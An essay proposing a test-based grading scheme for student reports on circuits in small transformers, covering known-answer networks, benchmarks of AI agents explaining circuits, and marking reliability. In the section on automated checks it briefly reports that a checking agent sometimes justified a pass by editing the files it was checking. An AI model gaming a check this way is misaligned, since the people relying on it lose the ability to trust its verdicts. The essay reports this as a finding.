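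Physics instructors already grade experimental skills in a similar way. *Resource Letter RBAI-2* (2018) describes rubrics that score abilities such as designing an experiment from 0 (missing) to 3 (adequate), based on students' lab write-ups. *Exploring active learning in physics with ISLE-based modules in high school* (2024) cites earlier research showing that college students typically take about eight weeks to develop these abilities and benefit from regular feedback. Instructors should therefore use the scheme on short exercises from the start, because introducing it in the final project would probably be too late.

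### Two reports on the same head

Suppose an instructor trains a two-layer transformer on sequences of 100 tokens, each a random block of 50 tokens repeated once. Two students, Maya and Tom, study head 1.3, which looks like an induction head.

Maya's report is polished. She writes that head 1.3 finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. One plot shows the head attending to that token. Another shows that ablating the head raises the loss far more than ablating other heads in its layer. A third shows that the head's output raises the score of the right answer.

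All three plots also fit a simpler rule, in which the head attends to the token 49 positions back without matching any tokens. The blocks are always 50 tokens long, so the token Maya describes is always in that position.

Tom's report is plainer, with one table, some clumsy sentences and a missing figure. He starts with the same hypothesis as Maya but notices that the training data would also reward counting positions. He therefore tests the head on blocks of 40 tokens, where the right answer is 39 positions back and the token 49 positions back is wrong. He measures

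logit(token 39 back) − logit(token 49 back)

before and after ablating the head. If the head matches tokens, ablation removes support for the right answer, so Tom predicts that the difference will fall by at least 2. If the head counts positions, ablation removes support for the wrong token, so the difference should rise. He submits both predictions before running the test.

The difference rises by 3.1, which refutes Tom's hypothesis. The new sequences are only 80 tokens long, so he also cuts some ordinary sequences to 80 tokens to check that the shorter length didn't disrupt the head. The head still favours the right answer on those. Other heads in the layer have little effect in the main test. Tom concludes that head 1.3 counts positions in this network, and adds that a network trained on blocks of varying length might learn to match tokens.

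| Criterion | Out of | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that can fail | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A serious rival | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A discriminating intervention | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A prediction recorded beforehand | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Suitable baselines | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Failed predictions reported | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A conclusion no stronger than the evidence | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total for testing** | **20** | **4** | **18** |
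| Completion | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Clarity | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| **Total for completion and clarity** | **20** | **19** | **13** |

Tom loses a point for not saying how far the difference should rise under the rival account, and another for testing only one network. If the difference had fallen as he predicted, he would still get 18. Maya would still get 4 if the head had turned out to match tokens, because nothing in her report could have shown otherwise.

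A course can grade both. Averaging the two totals would give Maya 11.5 and Tom 15.5, so Tom would have a reason to write more clearly and Maya a stronger reason to look for a rival hypothesis.

### Circuits with an answer key

In Maya and Tom's exercise, the instructor might not know which rule the head follows. Known-answer circuits solve this problem. Tracr, the compiler behind the hard-coded circuits that Shi and colleagues tested, produces networks with known mechanisms, but most of their weights are zero, so they look unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, provide 86 more realistic networks, nearly all trained to follow Tracr programs. The training works as follows:

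1. Take a program with separate steps, such as one that marks every "x" in a sequence and then calculates the proportion of "x" so far.
2. Assign each step to a component of a new transformer, choosing heads at random within the right layer.
3. During training, copy an assigned component's activation from a run on another input, make the same swap in the program, and penalise the network if the outputs differ.
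4. Swap the activations of unassigned components too, and penalise the network if its output changes.

Without the last step, a network could pass every test of its assigned components even if other components did part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they passed both kinds of swap 100% of the time on validation data.

An instructor can then use the program as an answer key, working out from it what a swap should do and comparing that with a student's prediction. Students could look up the public networks and their labels, but the instructor can train a new network, usually in 1–8 hours on a single workstation graphics card.

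The key has limits. Training keeps the unassigned components from affecting the output on the task's own inputs but doesn't ensure this for other inputs, so an unusual input might give a result that the program doesn't predict. The networks also perform small, tidy tasks. Méloux and colleagues found that several explanations of a small network can pass the same tests, so an instructor should not reject a student's account just because it differs from the program. It would be fairer to compare what the account and the program predict for a new swap.

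Published circuits make poorer answer keys. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads of the name-completion circuit and their roles from memory. The published labels can also be wrong. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary text samples.

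Any answer key can encourage students to aim for the expected result. *Confirming what we know* (Stein, Smith and Holmes, 2018) examined the lab notes of 107 groups in introductory physics courses and found questionable research practices, such as manipulating equipment or data, in about 30% of them. Most of these practices were connected with trying to confirm something. In *Surprise! Shifting students away from model-verifying frames in physics labs* (2018), students who saw their task as verifying a model ignored contradictory evidence. A student interviewed for *Dynamics of Productive Confirmation Framing in an Introductory Lab* (2024) assumed that discrepancies meant mistakes, because every group had the same procedure. Instructors could reduce this pressure by grading the tests before revealing the key, and by including networks like Tom's, where the obvious explanation is false.

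### When an AI agent writes the explanation

Known-answer circuits also let researchers measure how well AI agents explain circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 circuits from *InterpBench* with written annotations of what their 163 components do. An agent receives a circuit and examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It must sort each component into one of five categories, describe what it does, and work out what task the circuit performs.

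The team's agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), examines one component at a time. It observes the component's activations, forms a hypothesis about its role, then plans and runs an intervention to test that hypothesis. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three in total. The team ran HyVE with four language models and also ran a version that skipped the testing.

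| Model | Right category | Right task | Right task without testing | Code that ran | Test plan (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 65% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 69% | 80% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 60% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 24% | 62% | 0.71 |

Descriptions of individual components were harder, and the best model scored 0.59 out of 1. On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that followed from what they had observed. More errors came later, when a plan tested only part of a hypothesis or the code failed. GPT-5.4 wrote the best test plans, but barely half of its code ran.

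Testing helped, but the agent often described the task correctly without it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it did so for 69% of circuits. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also attempted 31 of the tasks without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same model, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four of the others, it worked out the answer from the examples without loading the network. An instructor who saw only the final description could not tell whether the agent had tested it.

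Success on the benchmark also didn't carry over reliably to a naturally trained model. The team used HyVE to explain ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or seems to use, to add three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight descriptions were correct and two were partly correct. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, seven were wrong. Gemini's descriptions often presented a signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it, a mistake a student might make after looking only at attention plots.

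Newer models still have trouble interpreting experiments. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, 131,072 candidate directions inside a language model and asked them to find the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at finding directions that respond to the concept and not to similar text, close to the experts' 98.9. The best score for using the direction to change what the model writes was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts. The agents designed useful comparisons but often misread the measurements.

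Running HyVE with one of the paid models cost $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit, so a student can cheaply buy a fluent explanation. This weakens the case for grading mainly on clarity. A test-based scheme is also vulnerable, because an agent can write a rival and a good test plan too, but a sound test is good evidence about the network, whoever designed it. To find out what the student understands, the instructor can describe a new intervention in class and ask the student what their explanation and its rival each predict.

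### Weak rivals and backdated predictions

Students could invent weak rivals to collect marks. Tom, for example, might have compared his hypothesis with the claim that head 1.3 does nothing, which a single ablation would refute. To prevent this, the scheme should award at most 1 point for the intervention when the rival is weak. Instructors can also have students exchange claims and propose rivals for each other. Students could then keep the suggested rival or defend a better one of their own.

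Instructors can guard against backdated predictions by requiring timestamped submissions that students can't change later. *Located but Not Releasable* archived a hash of its criteria before each measurement. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file. *Natural Ungrokking* keeps a public version history of its predictions for the same purpose. Neither method can rule out that someone had already run the experiment privately.

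The instructor can close most of this gap by choosing an intervention. After students submit their explanations, the instructor announces a test that none of them proposed, such as ablating head 1.3 on blocks of 45 tokens. Students write down the result they expect under their own explanation and under its rival, and then the instructor runs the test. If students already have the network, they need to write their predictions in a supervised session, because otherwise they could run the test first.

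Maya would wrongly predict that the ablation hurts the right answer, 44 positions back. She should still get full credit for the prediction if she derives it from her account, gives the size of the effect and states what would refute the account. Otherwise students would have a reason to make vague predictions that fit any result.

### Marking time and disagreement

Bai and colleagues' human evaluators spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, including rerunning the code and testing whether the findings generalised. At that rate, an instructor would need 66 hours to mark a class of 30. The proposed scheme takes less time because the instructor can ask for a one-page record of the claim, rival hypothesis, intervention, predictions and results, then rerun only the decisive test.

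Automated checks could help with the code. Bai and colleagues built an agent that usually checked projects by AI agents in under 30 minutes and projects by people in about an hour. It agreed with the human evaluators more than 80% of the time, caught 67 of the 87 problems they found, and reported 51 that they had missed. When the agent could read only the report, agreement fell to roughly 45%. These figures are preliminary because the evaluators were three of the researchers, and only one judged each project. In early runs, the agent sometimes justified a pass by editing the files it was checking, so instructors should give such a tool a read-only copy.

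Disagreement between markers is a more serious problem, because it affects the criterion worth the most points. In the AgenticInterpBench study, two people scored test plans from 0 to 2 for how directly each plan tested its hypothesis. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.46 on one set and 0.37 on another, compared with about 0.8 for descriptions of what components do. One plan shows why such judgements are difficult. HyVE's hypothesis was that a head calculates the proportion of "x" so far, and its plan was to ablate the head and see how the output changed. The plan got partial credit because the ablation couldn't show whether the head attends equally to all earlier positions or more to those with an "x".

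Markers might agree more if students had to list the accounts' predicted results side by side, because it is easier to see whether two predictions differ than to judge a whole plan. Instructors could also discuss a few sample reports before marking, and have two people score the intervention when a grade depends on it.

### Bad luck

A careful student's prediction can fail because of noise, a bug or a backup head. The student loses no marks for this, because the scheme gives the same marks for reporting a prediction whether it succeeds or fails. Students also gain nothing by choosing a hypothesis that is sure to fail, since a complete list of predictions can get full marks even if all of them succeeded.

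Students should keep their marks for the design if a run is invalid under conditions they set beforehand, for example because the network gets too few of the new prompts right. They should also be allowed to amend a plan, as long as the original stays on record. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* revised its plan after one early result, but kept its verdict on that result and applied the new rules only to later experiments.

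Luck could still affect the marks in other ways, since some heads are easier to explain and some claims have more obvious rivals. Giving everyone the same two or three networks would make the marks more comparable, but students could no longer choose their own topic.

### What a classroom trial would need to measure

Nobody has tried this scheme in a classroom. The evidence from physics suggests that students can learn from making predictions and from rubrics, but it doesn't show that either would help them test circuit explanations. Nobody knows how long marking would take, or whether students would learn to produce convincing rival explanations without getting better at finding real ones.

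A trial could use the scheme in half of a course's sections and grade the other half on completion and clarity. At the end, every student would explain the same new known-answer circuit and predict the results of several interventions the instructor chooses. If the scheme works, students graded under it should make more accurate predictions. Markers who don't know the answer could also score all the reports under both schemes, to test which scheme's marks better identify the true explanations.
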